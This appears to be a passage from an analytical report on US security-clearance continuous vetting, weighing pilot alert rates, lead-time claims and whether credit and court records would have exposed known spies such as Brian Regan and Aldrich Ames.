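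Supervisors and co-workers rarely report what they notice. PERSEREC's research in 20 agencies found that they were willing to report clear security infractions, but agonised over whether to report personal behaviour when they could not see how it related to security. In 2019 PERSEREC took serious events from five sets of official records, including criminal investigations and failed drug tests, and looked for a matching security report. Depending on the source, between 65 and 99 percent of the events had none. This is a strong argument for checking records, but also a reason to worry about problems that leave no record, because detecting them still depends on the same reluctant witnesses.

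### Whether record checks can replace reinvestigations

One argument for replacing the traditional reinvestigation is that some parts of it contribute little. PERSEREC published a review of 4,721 reinvestigation files in 2001. Kramer and colleagues report that the questionnaire, the interview and the credit report together identified 87 to 95 percent of cases with an issue, depending on the agency, and 92 to 100 percent of those in which the agency took action. Herbig and colleagues make the stronger claim that these three sources caught every case that ended in a denial or revocation. Both statements can be true if "action" includes milder measures.

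The Defense Security Service then tried leaving out the interviews with references and neighbours unless another source had raised a concern. It ran 15,668 top secret reinvestigations this way in fiscal 2003 and found no reason to extend 85 percent of them. To see what it had missed, it reopened a random sample of 391 unextended cases and carried out the missing interviews. Four cases produced something relevant, including the British marriage and the alcohol programme. In the other two, a neighbour suspected the person of paying bills late and a reference said the person spent a lot of money. If the sample was typical, the service missed something in about 136 of the 13,327 cases it did not extend that year. Leaving out the interviews cut the cost of reinvestigations by an estimated 22 percent.

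These savings could pay for many database checks. Verry (2002), in *Resource impact on DOD Single Scope Background Investigation-Periodic Reinvestigation initiative (SSBI-PR)*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, estimated that combining ACES with the shorter reinvestigation could identify more issue cases for the same money. None of the cases that automated checks missed entirely and the pilots followed up had ended in the loss of a clearance.

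The evidence for dropping interviews with neighbours and references does not justify dropping all interviews. The shorter reinvestigation still included an interview with the person and, where relevant, with colleagues and a former spouse. Two of the three most productive sources in the 2001 review depend on asking the clearance holder questions. Luckey and colleagues similarly thought that continuous evaluation could improve the existing system without completely replacing it.

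People don't always answer questions honestly. In a group of denied cases that Carney re-examined, the applicants had understated the seriousness of the problem 93 percent of the time. Carney had selected these cases because the person had not supplied the main evidence, so the figure is higher than it would be for applicants in general. It still supports using records to check what people say, although records are of little help with a subject that never comes up.

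Nobody lost a clearance over a missed issue, but that offers only limited reassurance. Adjudicators decide whether the known facts disqualify someone. A foreign friendship usually does not, but a counterintelligence officer might still want to know about it.

For secret clearances, the Navy results suggest that replacing one set of record checks with another loses very little, as long as people still fill in the questionnaire. The effect for top secret clearances is less certain. Continuous vetting keeps a five-yearly questionnaire for contractors, but without a scheduled reinvestigation, people whose records look clean are no longer routinely interviewed. None of the published comparisons tested that combination. The Homeland Security pilot gives the best indication of what it might miss, since the interview was the only source for 16 of the issues in the 30 cases that ACES passed as clean.

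The government could measure how much automated checks miss by repeating what the Defense Security Service did in 2003. It would interview a random sample of clearance holders who had set off no alerts and count the problems it found. A sample of 391 was enough then to put the miss rate below about 3 percent. A similar number of interviews would be a small expense for a programme that covers millions of people.

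## How many alerts were valid and led to action

PERSEREC's pilots mostly checked a batch of people once. The pilot that the Defense Department began in October 2014 covered far more people and rechecked them at intervals. It also produced the fullest public figures on what happens to an alert between the first database hit and the final decision.

The pilot started with about 100,000 military, civilian and contractor clearance holders. Enrolment rose to 225,000 in December 2015 and 500,000 in December 2016, in line with targets that the Federation of American Scientists had reported in 2015. The department did not enrol its general officers and senior civilian executives until the next expansion, so the results do not cover them.

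### From alert to outcome

By February 2017 the pilot had produced 12,400 alerts, according to GAO. Analysts judged 2,064 of them valid, meaning new, relevant and about the right person. These alerts concerned 1,816 people, and the department had completed 1,307 of the resulting cases.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled, December 2016 | 500,000 | |
| Alerts | 12,400 | 2.5 for every 100 people enrolled |
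| Valid alerts | 2,064 | 17% of alerts |
| People with a valid alert | 1,816 | 0.36% of people enrolled |
| Completed cases | 1,307 | |
| Closed favourably, with a note on the record | 859 | 66% of completed cases |
| Person had left or no longer needed access | 375 | 29% of completed cases |
| Revocation, condition or warning | 62 | 5% of completed cases |

About one in six of the 12,400 alerts had been found valid. The final share may have been higher, since some alerts could still have been awaiting review. About 1 in 275 of the people enrolled had a valid alert, and about 1 in 8,000 had received a revocation, condition or warning by February 2017.

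Adjudicators closed two-thirds of the completed cases favourably, so a "valid" alert usually concerned a problem too small to affect the clearance. Such an alert can still be useful, because the record of a tax debt that an adjudicator judged tolerable may matter if a second debt appears.

The cases of the 375 people who had left or no longer needed access are harder to interpret. Some may have resigned rather than fight to keep a clearance, while others would have left anyway, as people in the armed forces regularly do. GAO does not report how many were in each group. Without these cases, the share ending in a revocation, condition or warning would be about 7 percent.

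The outcomes GAO lists add up to 1,296, 11 short of the 1,307 completed cases, and GAO does not explain the gap. Even if all 11 ended badly for the person, the adverse share would rise only from 4.7 to 5.6 percent. The unfinished cases could matter more. If each case corresponds to one person, about 509 were still open, and revocations probably take longest because the person has a right to respond. The final share of adverse outcomes may therefore have been higher than 5 percent.

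In September 2017, Daniel Payne, then director of the Defense Security Service, said that 48 of the 500,000 people in the pilot had lost their clearances, or about 1 in 10,000, Federal News Network reported. Payne added that in other cases a commander or supervisor had talked to the person, issued a letter of warning or removed access to certain data. Some of these milder responses may be missing from the adjudicators' statistics, which staff were compiling by hand. We can't subtract Payne's 48 from GAO's 62 to get the number of conditions and warnings, because Payne was speaking seven months later.

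### Why the yield was so far below the Army's

In the Army pilot of 2012–13, ACES flagged 21.7 percent of the people it checked, about 60 times the 0.36 percent who had a valid alert in the larger pilot.

Part of the gap comes from the screening that each alert had to pass. The published accounts of the Army pilot mention no comparable check on each flag, so it may be fairer to compare the Army's flags with all 12,400 alerts before screening. But even if each alert concerned a different person, only 2.5 percent of the people enrolled would have had one, about a ninth of the Army's rate.

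Many people had also not been in the pilot for long. More than half of the 500,000 joined after December 2015. By February 2017, the average person had been enrolled for about 15 months if enrolment grew steadily, or about 10 months if people joined in large groups just before each milestone. The Army's checks could cover the time since a person's last investigation, but there is no public information on whether a new enrollee's first check in the later pilot did the same.

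The later pilot also had fewer sources: seven in February 2017, compared with more than 40 databases for ACES. In September 2017, Payne spoke of "about 22 different databases". The seven sources and the nine then in development total only 16, so Payne may have been counting individual databases, since one source can give access to several.

Different thresholds could explain some of the gap, but neither set is public. They are unlikely to be the main explanation, because a higher threshold mostly removes minor cases and should leave the serious ones. The Army revoked or suspended the clearances of 2.9 percent of the people in its pilot. In the larger pilot, revocations, conditions and warnings together came to 0.012 percent of those enrolled. Even if every unfinished case had ended in an adverse decision, and everyone who left had faced one too, the total would be 946 people, or 0.19 percent,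 about a fifteenth of the Army's share. The beta test of 2004–05 seems to have used stricter thresholds than the Army pilot, yet adjudicators took action on about 0.7 percent of the people in it.

This suggests that missing sources and a shorter period of checking were bigger causes than thresholds. The rule about new information may also have lowered the count of serious outcomes. If a commander had already reported an arrest, the alert about it was not valid, and a revocation over that arrest would presumably not have counted as a result of the pilot.

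### Wrong people and repeated alerts

Analysts had not validated about 10,300 of the 12,400 alerts by February 2017. Some concerned the wrong person, some repeated an earlier alert, and others were about matters the government already knew of or that had no bearing on a clearance. GAO gives no breakdown, so there is no public rate of false matches. The department listed duplicate alerts among the pilot's lessons, and ODNI officials told GAO that they had talked with the department about counting false positives.

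Payne explained that false matches can arise because public records do not always include a Social Security number or date of birth. Even a low error rate creates a lot of work in a large population. If the searches had wrongly matched 1 in 100 of the 500,000 people, they would have produced 5,000 false alerts, more than twice the number of valid ones.

Duplicates can arise even when every match is correct. The same arrest may appear in a police database, a state index and a court file, and a system that queries each every month could return it many times. Analysts seem to have removed most repeats before they called an alert valid. The 2,064 valid alerts concerned 1,816 people, so at most 248 people had more than one.

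ODNI officials said in GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2021) that personnel security officers could spend about 20 hours a month sifting through alerts and following them up. In 2017 the government's investigations bureau offered other agencies a continuous evaluation check for $45 a person, but the customer agency had to adjudicate the results itself and pay extra for any further investigation.

### The State Department and the intelligence agencies

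The State Department began a smaller pilot in January 2015. It paid a public-records provider for checks on about 8,600 people and compared the results with their security files. The records covered matters beyond the usual scope of an investigation, but their quality varied and some jurisdictions did not take part. In 2016 the department extended the pilot to everyone in its top secret and similarly sensitive posts, and shifted its attention to the alerts. Reviewers checked whether each alert was new, accurate and relevant, and noted minor matters, such as traffic violations, for the person's next reinvestigation.

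By March 2017 the department had revoked no clearances because of the checks. The pilot had cost about $2.4 million by April, of which ODNI paid roughly a third. The public account does not give the size of the expanded group, the number of alerts or the share that were valid, so readers cannot calculate a yield or a cost per person.

State's pilot led to no revocations, which is roughly what the Defense Department's results would predict. At Payne's rate of 48 in 500,000, a group of 8,600 would have about one revocation. At the Army's rate of 55 in 3,370, it would have about 140. The comparison is loose because State's pilot grew well beyond its original group and used different records, but the Army pilot still looks like the unusual one of the three.

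ODNI ran its own one-year pilot starting in September 2016. The results are not public, and GAO left the details out of its report because ODNI considered them sensitive. GAO also withheld some details of State's pilot for the same reason. According to ODNI, no other agency had piloted the checks by February 2017, so any separate CIA or FBI results would have to come from later years. ClearanceJobs reported that the CIA had enrolled about half of its employees by 2021, but gave no count of alerts.

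In a 2021 report, GAO disclosed some of the information it could not publish in 2017. In the first phase of the government-wide programme, ODNI had required more than 70 agencies to run a credit check and an FBI criminal history check on at least 5 percent of their staff eligible for top secret access.

### Alert counts since 2018

For fiscal years 2017 to 2020, some agencies sent ODNI the number of issues the systems had flagged, the actions that followed and the hours staff had spent. ODNI officials told GAO that they had used these figures on site visits and to check compliance, but had not analysed them to see how well the programme worked. In 2017 they had said they could evaluate the programme once they had a year of data. In 2019 they said they would have to wait for full implementation, and in March 2021 they were waiting for every agency to have access to all seven kinds of check.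 GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring performance measures.

The full standard for continuous evaluation covers seven kinds of check: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit and public records. The interim standard covers only eligibility, terrorism and criminal activity. In March 2021, about 3.3 million people were in a system that met the interim standard, but only five agencies met the full one. An overall alert rate from that period would therefore mix people under very different levels of scrutiny.

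The public figures since then are mostly counts of alerts. In June 2024, ClearanceJobs' *How Security Clearance Reform Makes All of Government More Efficient* put the number of previously unreported alerts at 54,000 so far that year, among 4.4 million people enrolled. If the count began in January, that is a little under 30,000 a quarter.

The main official series is a quarterly chart of DCSA alerts from the Performance Accountability Council. It separates "actionable" alerts, which concern previously unknown issues, from alerts about issues that the person or someone else had already reported. The bars have no printed values. In *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a July 2026 article for a recruitment site, Jones estimated the number of actionable alerts by measuring the bars. This method reproduced two figures that GAO had published.

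| Period | Actionable alerts in a quarter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | about 30,000 | GAO, cited by Jones |
| April–June 2025 | over 100,000 | GAO, cited by Jones |
| July–September 2025 | about 125,000 | Jones's estimate |
| October–December 2025 | about 50,000 | Jones's estimate |
| January–March 2026 | about 53,000 | Jones's estimate |

Misconduct among clearance holders is unlikely to have quadrupled in about two years and then fallen by more than half in three months. Enrolment cannot explain the rise either, because the government had already enrolled 4.4 million people by June 2024. New data sources may account for some of it. Staff may also have processed alerts at a different pace. The council says it counts alerts "triaged", so an effort to clear a backlog would look like a surge. The government shutdown in October and November 2025 may have held down the count for that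 quarter, but the count barely recovered in the next one. The council has not explained the changes.

The definition may also have changed. The Performance Accountability Council labelled both categories "NSS" (presumably national security staff) in the edition covering the end of 2025, but not in the edition for spring 2026. If the newer count includes public trust staff, it covers people whose checks have been narrower. In 2024 their monitoring did not include financial records, according to Biometric Update's *DCSA rolls out continuous vetting for non sensitive federal workforce*.

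The Performance Accountability Council also gives a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled, or about 4.5 a year. This newer rate is roughly ten times the rate of valid alerts in the 2014–17 pilot, which was 0.3 to 0.5 a year for every 100 people, depending on which of the two estimates of average time enrolled is used.

More sources probably explain part of that increase, but "actionable" may also be a weaker standard than "valid". The council's description requires only that nobody had reported the issue before, and does not mention confirming the person's identity or judging whether the issue matters under the guidelines. Jones takes the term to mean new information that requires review, which would put an actionable alert at an earlier stage than a valid one. No official figure since 2017 gives the share of alerts that passed the full test.

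The Department of Homeland Security appears to count alerts even more broadly. Jamison reports that it handled more than 500,000 in a single quarter of 2026, with an average review time of 13 days. That is about ten times the number of actionable alerts DCSA had recently been recording per quarter for everyone it vets, so it is very unlikely that most of them were new and relevant issues. The department rated 92 percent of them low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high, which works out to about 10,000 high-risk alerts in three months. The published figures do not show what the department means by "high risk".

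### Types of issue, self-reports and revocations

Officials have described the kinds of problem that continuous vetting finds but have not published how often it finds each one. Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting* quotes an official named Kerben, who listed arrests, foreign travel, changes in marital status, and financial and civil actions that people had forgotten to report. A total that counts a marriage the same as a felony arrest gives little idea of how much risk the programme finds. In September 2026, contractors asked DCSA what types of alert it was generating and how long they took to resolve, according to ClearanceJobs. DCSA replied that it was collecting more information.

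The share of alerts about issues people had already reported themselves is also unavailable. The council's chart combines self-reports with reports from other people, and Jones's estimates cover only the new issues. The share would be useful to know because, if most alerts repeated what people had already disclosed, the checks would mainly confirm that self-reporting works.

There is even less information about outcomes. In February 2026 the acting director of DCSA told a House committee that earlier leaders had given the committee too favorable a picture of the agency. The written statement, *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* (Overbaugh, 2026), describes DCSA's workload but doesn't count alerts, valid alerts or revocations. It reports 7,600 investigations of specific issues in fiscal 2025. Even if all of them had followed an alert, they would equal only about 3 percent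 of the actionable alerts from the second half of that year. Some serious alerts led to a full reinvestigation instead, so the share that prompted an investigation could be higher. That share may also have risen since, because follow-up investigations increased in spring 2026.

Better reporting would not help much unless the underlying records were accurate and complete. GAO tested ODNI's 2024 statistics and found that 86 percent of the statistics on continuous vetting were inaccurate or incomplete. ODNI officials also told GAO that they used the data to assess progress towards their goals only for timeliness.

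The number of formal cases against clearances gives a rough idea of how rarely contractors face losing one. In one year, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons, which set out the case against a clearance. That is about one for every 900 contractor staff under continuous vetting. Some of these statements concerned first-time applicants or cases that didn't start with an alert, so alerts must account for fewer. But someone who resigns after an alert may never receive a statement.

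## How much sooner problems were found

Lead time is the usual measure of how much time continuous evaluation saves. It is the time between an alert and the date the person's next reinvestigation was due. If an alert arrives in March 2017 and the reinvestigation was due in March 2021, the lead time is four years.

How soon the government can act also depends on how long an arrest or a bad debt takes to produce an alert, and how long the alert takes to produce a decision. A delay before the alert shortens the lead time slightly, but a delay after it has no effect on the lead time. A case could therefore count as a success with a lead time of six years even if the person still had access to secrets two years after the alert.

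### The official figures

In the Defense Department's pilot, alerts came an average of 6 years 7 months before the next reinvestigation for people with secret clearances, and 1 year 5 months before it for those with top secret clearances. Staff at the department's adjudication office tracked these figures by hand through February 2017, and GAO published them. That September, Daniel Payne of the Defense Security Service gave similar figures for the 48 people who had lost their clearances, Federal News Network reported. The information that led to the revocations was found an average of 6 years 4 months early for secret clearances and about a year and a half early for top secret. The three-month difference between the two secret-level averages means little, because even if all 48 people had held secret clearances, chance alone could have moved their average by about ten months either way.

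There are no comparable figures from the earlier pilots. Herbig and colleagues report that the beta test found cases sooner than the existing system did, but they don't say how much sooner.

The most recent figures are higher. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025), citing the Defense Department, reports that problems were found seven years sooner for secret clearances and three years sooner for top secret. It does not give the number of cases, the period covered or the method.

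In October 2021, William Lietzau, then director of DCSA, told reporters about one case, an employee wanted for attempted murder and assault. DCSA validated the alert about the employee five and a half years before the next reinvestigation, according to Military Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021).

### What the calendar alone would produce

Some of this lead time comes from the schedule and would appear however good the checks were. If problems arise evenly through the cycle and the system catches each one at once, the average lead time is half the cycle, which is 5 years for secret clearances and 2 years 6 months for top secret. In a ten-year cycle, for example, a problem in the first month has a lead time of almost ten years, and one in the last month has almost none.

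The average lead time is shorter if the alerts come from a single sweep of old records. A sweep finds more problems among people late in their cycle because they have had more time to accumulate them, but these people have the least time left before their next reinvestigation. If people are spread evenly through the cycle, the average lead time is one-third of the cycle.

| | Secret (10-year cycle) | Top secret (5-year cycle) |
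|---|---|---|
| Problems arise evenly and are caught at once | 5 years | 2 years 6 months |
| One sweep of accumulated records | 3 years 4 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Pilot, February 2017 | 6 years 7 months | 1 year 5 months |
| Revocations, September 2017 | 6 years 4 months | about 1 year 6 months |
| Continuous vetting, January 2025 | 7 years | 3 years |

The pilot's lead time for secret clearances is well above what the investigation schedule alone would produce, and its lead time for top secret is well below. But the average alert came 3 years 5 months after the last investigation for secret clearances and 3 years 7 months after it for top secret, calculated by subtracting each lead time from the length of its investigation cycle. Because these intervals are almost the same, nearly all of the five-year difference in lead time comes from the longer schedule for secret clearances.

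That schedule was out of date. The government had adopted a five-year cycle for secret clearances but ignored it after losing much of its capacity to investigate, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Issues Guidance on 6 Year Periodic Reinvestigations and Special Access Programs* (2018). With a five-year cycle, the same secret-level alerts would have had an average lead time of 1 year 7 months.

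### Why the figures differ from the calendar

A first sweep of old records would produce an average lead time of 1 year 8 months, which could explain most of the shortfall at top secret. Overdue reinvestigations may have lowered the average further. In early 2014, about 22 percent of secret and top secret clearance holders were overdue and their agencies had not yet requested a reinvestigation, according to the White House review that Federal News Network covered. An alert about such a person has no lead time, because the due date has already passed. Delays in receiving records are a less likely explanation. Records would have had to arrive more than two years late for delays alone to lower the average from 2 years 6 months to 1 year 5 months.

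Because a sweep and slow records both lower the average, the most likely explanation for the high figure for secret clearances is that most of the people enrolled were early in their cycle. Many people in the armed forces get a secret clearance when they join, then leave long before ten years are up, so relatively few reach the later years. The pilot's results fit this, since 29 percent of its completed cases concerned people who had left or no longer needed access. The department has not published how long it had been since the enrollees' last investigations, which would show whether most were early in their cycle.

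Changes in who was enrolled may also have raised the later figures. Payne said that the next half-million people would include holders of interim clearances, who were waiting for final approval and so were at the start of their cycle. In 2018 the government also began enrolling some people instead of reinvestigating them. DCSA's *CE Deferment FAQ* (2020) describes how officials screened the questionnaire of each person who was due and then chose between enrolment and a full reinvestigation. If DCSA restarted the clock for the people it enrolled, an alert soon afterwards would have a lead time of nearly a whole cycle.

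The top secret cycle had also grown to six years because of the backlog, according to a March 2017 job aid that Jones cites. Half of that is three years, the lead time reported in 2025. Much of the apparent doubling of lead time at top secret could therefore come from a longer cycle and a different mix of people rather than from faster detection.

### What would have happened without the alert

Lead time is calculated as if, without the alert, the government would not have learned of the problem until the next reinvestigation was due. The real gain is the time between the alert and when the government would otherwise have found out, which could be before or after that due date.

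Self-reports, supervisors and the police can all bring that date forward. An alert counted as valid if the issue was new on the day it arrived, even if someone would have reported the issue soon afterwards. If an alert about an arrest arrives on a Monday and the person would have reported the arrest that Friday, the lead time may be six years, but the problem is found only four days sooner.

PERSEREC's 2019 comparison found that 1 to 35 percent of serious events had a matching security report. Roughly, if 35 percent of the problems behind the pilot's secret-level alerts would have come out promptly anyway, the average gain would fall from 6 years 7 months to about 4 years 3 months. At 1 percent, it would hardly change.

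In the most dramatic of Lietzau's examples, DCSA received a terrorism alert about a person in January 2021, three days after enrolling them and eight years before their next reinvestigation, according to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*. Eight years may overstate how much sooner the problem was found, because the alert existed only because another government agency was already investigating the person. That agency might have made an arrest or warned the Defense Department well before the reinvestigation. The alert may still have been very valuable, since even a few weeks matter when somebody is suspected of planning an attack.

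Enrolment may also change what people report. Defense Department officials told GAO they expected clearance holders to disclose more once they knew about the checks. Lead time would not include this benefit, because a problem the person reports first does not produce a valid alert.

Late reinvestigations make the real gain larger than the official figure. In fiscal 2016 the fastest 90 percent of reinvestigations took between 209 and 227 days on average, so even one that began on time would typically finish about seven months later. Many began late, and ClearanceJobs reported in 2018 that many top secret holders did not have their paperwork submitted until year six or get a favourable decision until year eight. The pilot's average top secret alert, at 3 years 7 months, would have come almost four and a half years before such a decision.

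The backlog was at its worst around then. The main investigating bureau had about 725,000 open cases of all kinds in 2018, but fewer than 200,000 by early 2021, and the average time to process a top secret clearance fell from 411 days to 141. The same lead time was therefore a larger real gain in 2018 than in 2021.

DCSA stopped offering most reinvestigations in June 2026, so lead time usually can't be measured from a reinvestigation due date any more. An agency can still calculate it against the old schedule, but each year that schedule becomes a poorer guide to what would otherwise happen. For contractors, the questionnaire due every five years would be a more realistic comparison.

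### How long records and decisions take

The published pilot results do not measure how long an arrest, a court judgment or an unpaid debt took to reach the system. The system can find a debt only after it is overdue and a lender has reported it. Police or courts have to record a case and pass it on to a database the system can search. The system then has to run its next check.

Only the last part can be estimated from public information, based on how often the Defense Department ran its checks. If records arrive at random times, the average wait is about two weeks for a monthly check, six weeks for a quarterly one and six months for an annual one. GAO does not say which sources the department checked only once a year.

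The White House review found that some state and local police departments refused to share records with background investigators, while others lacked the technology to do so. State Department officials cited similar gaps in records as a reason to keep reinvestigations.

A record that arrives promptly may still contain too little to act on. Aaron Alexis, the Navy Yard gunman, was arrested in 2004 for shooting out the tires of a truck. The FBI database that investigators searched in 2007 listed the arrest and the dropped charges, but not that Alexis had told police about an anger-fuelled "black-out". An automated alert based on that entry would have lacked the same detail, and someone would still have had to get the police file.

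Follow-up of this kind is part of the delay between an alert and a decision, and there are only scattered figures on how long that delay lasts. GAO reported that the CIA had closed only about a quarter of its alerts by April 2021. The 13-day average that Jamison reports for Homeland Security covers the review of alerts and may not include the final decision on a clearance.

Cases that need an investigation join the same queue as new applicants. DCSA's inventory rose from 101,000 to 121,000 cases in the spring quarter of 2026, partly because of follow-up on alerts, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Initial investigations for the most sensitive posts averaged 82 days that quarter. The council does not report a separate time for investigations that begin with an alert. An agency can suspend a person's access while it waits, as the Army did in its pilot.

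### An arrest in year two

Suppose police arrest someone for assault exactly two years after the investigation for their secret clearance. The arrest takes two months to reach a database, and a quarterly check finds it a month later. The alert comes at 2 years 3 months, so the official lead time on a ten-year cycle is 7 years 9 months. The real gain depends on what would have happened otherwise. (The delays here are assumptions, chosen for illustration.)

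| Without the alert | Real gain |
|---|---|
| The reinvestigation begins on time and finds the arrest at once | 7 years 9 months |
| The reinvestigation begins a year late | 8 years 9 months |
| The government follows the five-year rule | 2 years 9 months |
| The person leaves after four years, undetected | 1 year 9 months |
| A supervisor reports the arrest six months after it happens | 3 months |

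If the adjudicator then takes nine months to revoke the clearance and nobody suspends access in the meantime, the person keeps access until year three. The alert then prevents only one year of access for the person who would have left after four years.

### What the time is worth

Learning of a debt several years sooner can be useful even if the alert comes a few months late, because debts usually grow gradually. A manager who knows early can suggest counselling or a repayment plan before the person becomes desperate. That may help the employee even if it prevents no espionage.

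Active theft of secrets is different because the damage can be complete within hours. Payne described a company that caught two employees downloading its intellectual property before they left for a competitor. Its engineers estimated that the theft would have cost about $5 billion in future sales. The company caught the two employees through the downloading itself rather than through an outside record.

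Outside records could still help against a spy who works for years, if the payments or other misconduct leave a trace. Someone who hands over documents every month would make about 79 deliveries in 6 years 7 months, and an early alert that ended their access could prevent most of them. If they instead copied everything in one weekend, an alert the following month would prevent none of the theft, even if it came years before the next reinvestigation.

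## Would records have exposed known spies and leakers?

Early alerts protect secrets only if spies and leakers tend to have records that trigger alerts. Since the 1980s, PERSEREC has collected public information on known offenders and coded it into databases. Many had debts, and some had taken drugs or broken other laws. But its studies do not show that such problems were more common among spies than among other clearance holders. In most of the best-known cases, the useful record appeared too late or never existed.

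### What the offender studies counted

*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) examined 150 Americans who had spied or tried to. The series grew to 173 people in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) and 209 in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017). Besides spying for foreign governments, the 2017 report counts leaks to the press, illegal exports of military technology, theft of trade secrets, and work as an undeclared foreign agent.

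Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019), in *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, studied a narrower group of 83 people who had removed Defense Department material without permission, were arrested after November 1985, and were convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. The two studies are not independent because some people appear in both, including Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency.

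| Problem or trait reported in public sources | Herbig and Wiskoff (150 people) | Herbig, 2017 (209 people) | Jaros and colleagues (83 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 58 (39%) | 68 (33%) | 9 (11%) |
| Unexplained wealth or spending | 27 (18%) | 44 (21%) | 8 (10%) |
| Illegal drugs | 40 (27%) | no figure | 12 (14%) |
| Heavy drinking or alcohol-related incidents | 40 (27%) | no figure | 12 (14%) |
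| Other crime | 11 (7%) | no figure | 25 (30%) |
| Volunteered | 94 of 148 (64%) | 120 of 207 (58%) | 47 (57%) |

Differing definitions explain some of the wide gaps. For crime, Herbig and Wiskoff counted only acts against people or property, while Jaros and colleagues also counted allegations and admissions. Only 13 of their 83 offenders had committed a serious crime or a series of lesser ones. For debt, the right-hand column counts only the 9 people who could not or would not pay what they owed. Including every kind of financial problem in the official guidelines raises the number to 21, or 25 percent.

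Money was nevertheless the most common motive in that group, cited for 40 of the 83. Since only 21 people showed any financial problem, at least 19 of the 40 who acted for money showed none. Jaros and colleagues concluded that these offenders were mostly greedy rather than short of cash. This is a problem for continuous evaluation, because credit records show missed payments but not a desire for more money.

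Alcohol and drug problems also left fewer records than the totals suggest. Of the 12 people with an alcohol problem, only 3 had been in an incident away from work, such as drunk driving. Only one person in the group had failed a drug test. Others may have been arrested for possession, but the published counts don't separate arrests from conduct that was discovered later.

The share who volunteered matters because credit and court records would not show the most common first step volunteers take. Among those who began since 1990, that step was contacting a foreign embassy. The FBI has some chance of noticing the contact because it watches the embassies that spies are likely to approach.

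### Why the shares need a comparison group

Suppose a third of spies had trouble with debt. If a third of all clearance holders did too, knowing about people's debts would not help a security officer identify spies. If only 5 percent of other clearance holders did, debt trouble would be more than six times as common among spies. It would then be a warning sign, though a weak one because spying is so rare.

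None of the three studies in the table has a comparison group. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 percent of the offenders they studied had shown at least one behaviour or condition of concern under the official guidelines, but said they could not tell whether that rate was higher than among cleared staff in general.

The pilots give only a rough idea of how offenders compare with other clearance holders. In the Army's 2012–13 test, ACES flagged about 22 percent of ordinary cleared personnel. That isn't far below the 25 percent of offenders who had a financial problem or the 30 percent who showed some sign of other crime. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a flag could concern any kind of issue, but they are a reason to doubt that spies stand out clearly in the records.

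The offender figures also have errors in opposite directions. Reporters and investigators examine a spy's life closely after an arrest, so they find debts and drinking that nobody would have looked for in a colleague. But the researchers had to record a problem as absent when the sources didn't mention it, and obscure cases got little coverage. It isn't clear which error is larger.

Some of the most striking figures are nearly circular. All 83 people in the Defense Department study broke the guideline on handling protected information, but taking secrets home is itself a breach of that guideline. Of the 82 who broke the guideline on personal conduct, 80 did so simply by breaking a written commitment to their employer. The theft has usually begun by the time somebody does either of these things.

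A better study would run the same automated checks on convicted offenders and on colleagues of the same age, rank and clearance level, using only records that existed before the offence began. PERSEREC has the list of offenders and built the system, so it was well placed to do this.

### How many offenders the checks could have reached

Continuous evaluation covers people with clearances, but 62 of the 209 people in Herbig's 2017 study held none when they began their offenses. The share without a clearance rose from 18 percent among those who began before 1980 to 43 percent among those who began since 1990. Part of the rise reflects the wider definition of espionage, because a private dealer can try to sell military hardware to Iran without a clearance.

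Checks might still have reached 21 of the 62 indirectly, because each had an accomplice with current access to secrets who could have been enrolled. Another ten relied on what they remembered from earlier jobs, but nobody would have been checking their records after they left those jobs.

The case of Randy Jeffries, who offered secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, shows that an accurate record may do little to protect secrets if an employer lets uncleared staff get at them. Jeffries had lost his clearance along with a clerk's job at the FBI, and had been through several years of drug rehabilitation. He had no clearance in his next job, as a messenger for a company that transcribed classified testimony, but the company handled its papers so carelessly that he could take a pile of them home.

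ACES could search the Treasury's file of cash transactions above $10,000, but most recent offenders were paid too little to trigger a report. Of the 50 people since 1990 whose payments are known, only 12 received $10,000 or more in total, so at most about a quarter could have produced even one report from their earnings. In the group that began before 1980, 25 of 54 received that much. More than two-thirds of the recent offenders received nothing, in many cases because the FBI caught them first or because they weren't acting for money.

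A payment also arrives after the spying has started, so an alert about it helps only if the person would have kept spying. About half of the recent group either never managed to pass anything or spied for less than a year, while 12 of the 67 spied for five years or more.

Debt is more promising because it can appear before the spying starts. The 68 people with debt trouble in the 2017 study had it in the six months before they began spying, and an immediate financial crisis seems to have prompted the decision for 16 people. It isn't known how many of these debts were in a credit file or would have crossed an ACES threshold. The accounts come mostly from press reports, and some of the debts may have been private loans or bills that were not yet overdue.

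### Paid spies

Brian Regan's case is probably the best argument for credit checks. Regan, who worked at the agency that runs American spy satellites, took more than 20,000 pages of documents out of the building. He was deep in credit card debt when he set out to sell secrets. A credit check could have raised an alert before he offered secrets to anyone, and a manager who knew about the debt might have watched him more closely or helped him deal with it. But an adjudicator might equally have accepted a repayment plan and closed the case, as adjudicators did with most valid alerts in the later Defense Department pilot.

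Aldrich Ames is the usual example given for checking bank records, which might have exposed him but could not have saved the sources he betrayed in his first months. Banks reported some of his large cash transactions to the Treasury while he was spying, so the evidence was in the kind of database that ACES later searched. But the cash was payment for secrets he had already sold. He began spying in April 1985, and by June he had given Moscow the names of many of the most valuable American sources in the Soviet Union.

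An alert could still have shortened Ames's spying, which continued until his arrest in February 1994, but only if somebody had doubted his explanation for the money. He told colleagues that it came from his wife's family, and an analyst who saw a large deposit might well have accepted that. The deposit records were useful once investigators suspected Ames and could compare his deposits to his meetings with Soviet officials. It is much less clear that the records would have distinguished him from everyone else with an unusual deposit.

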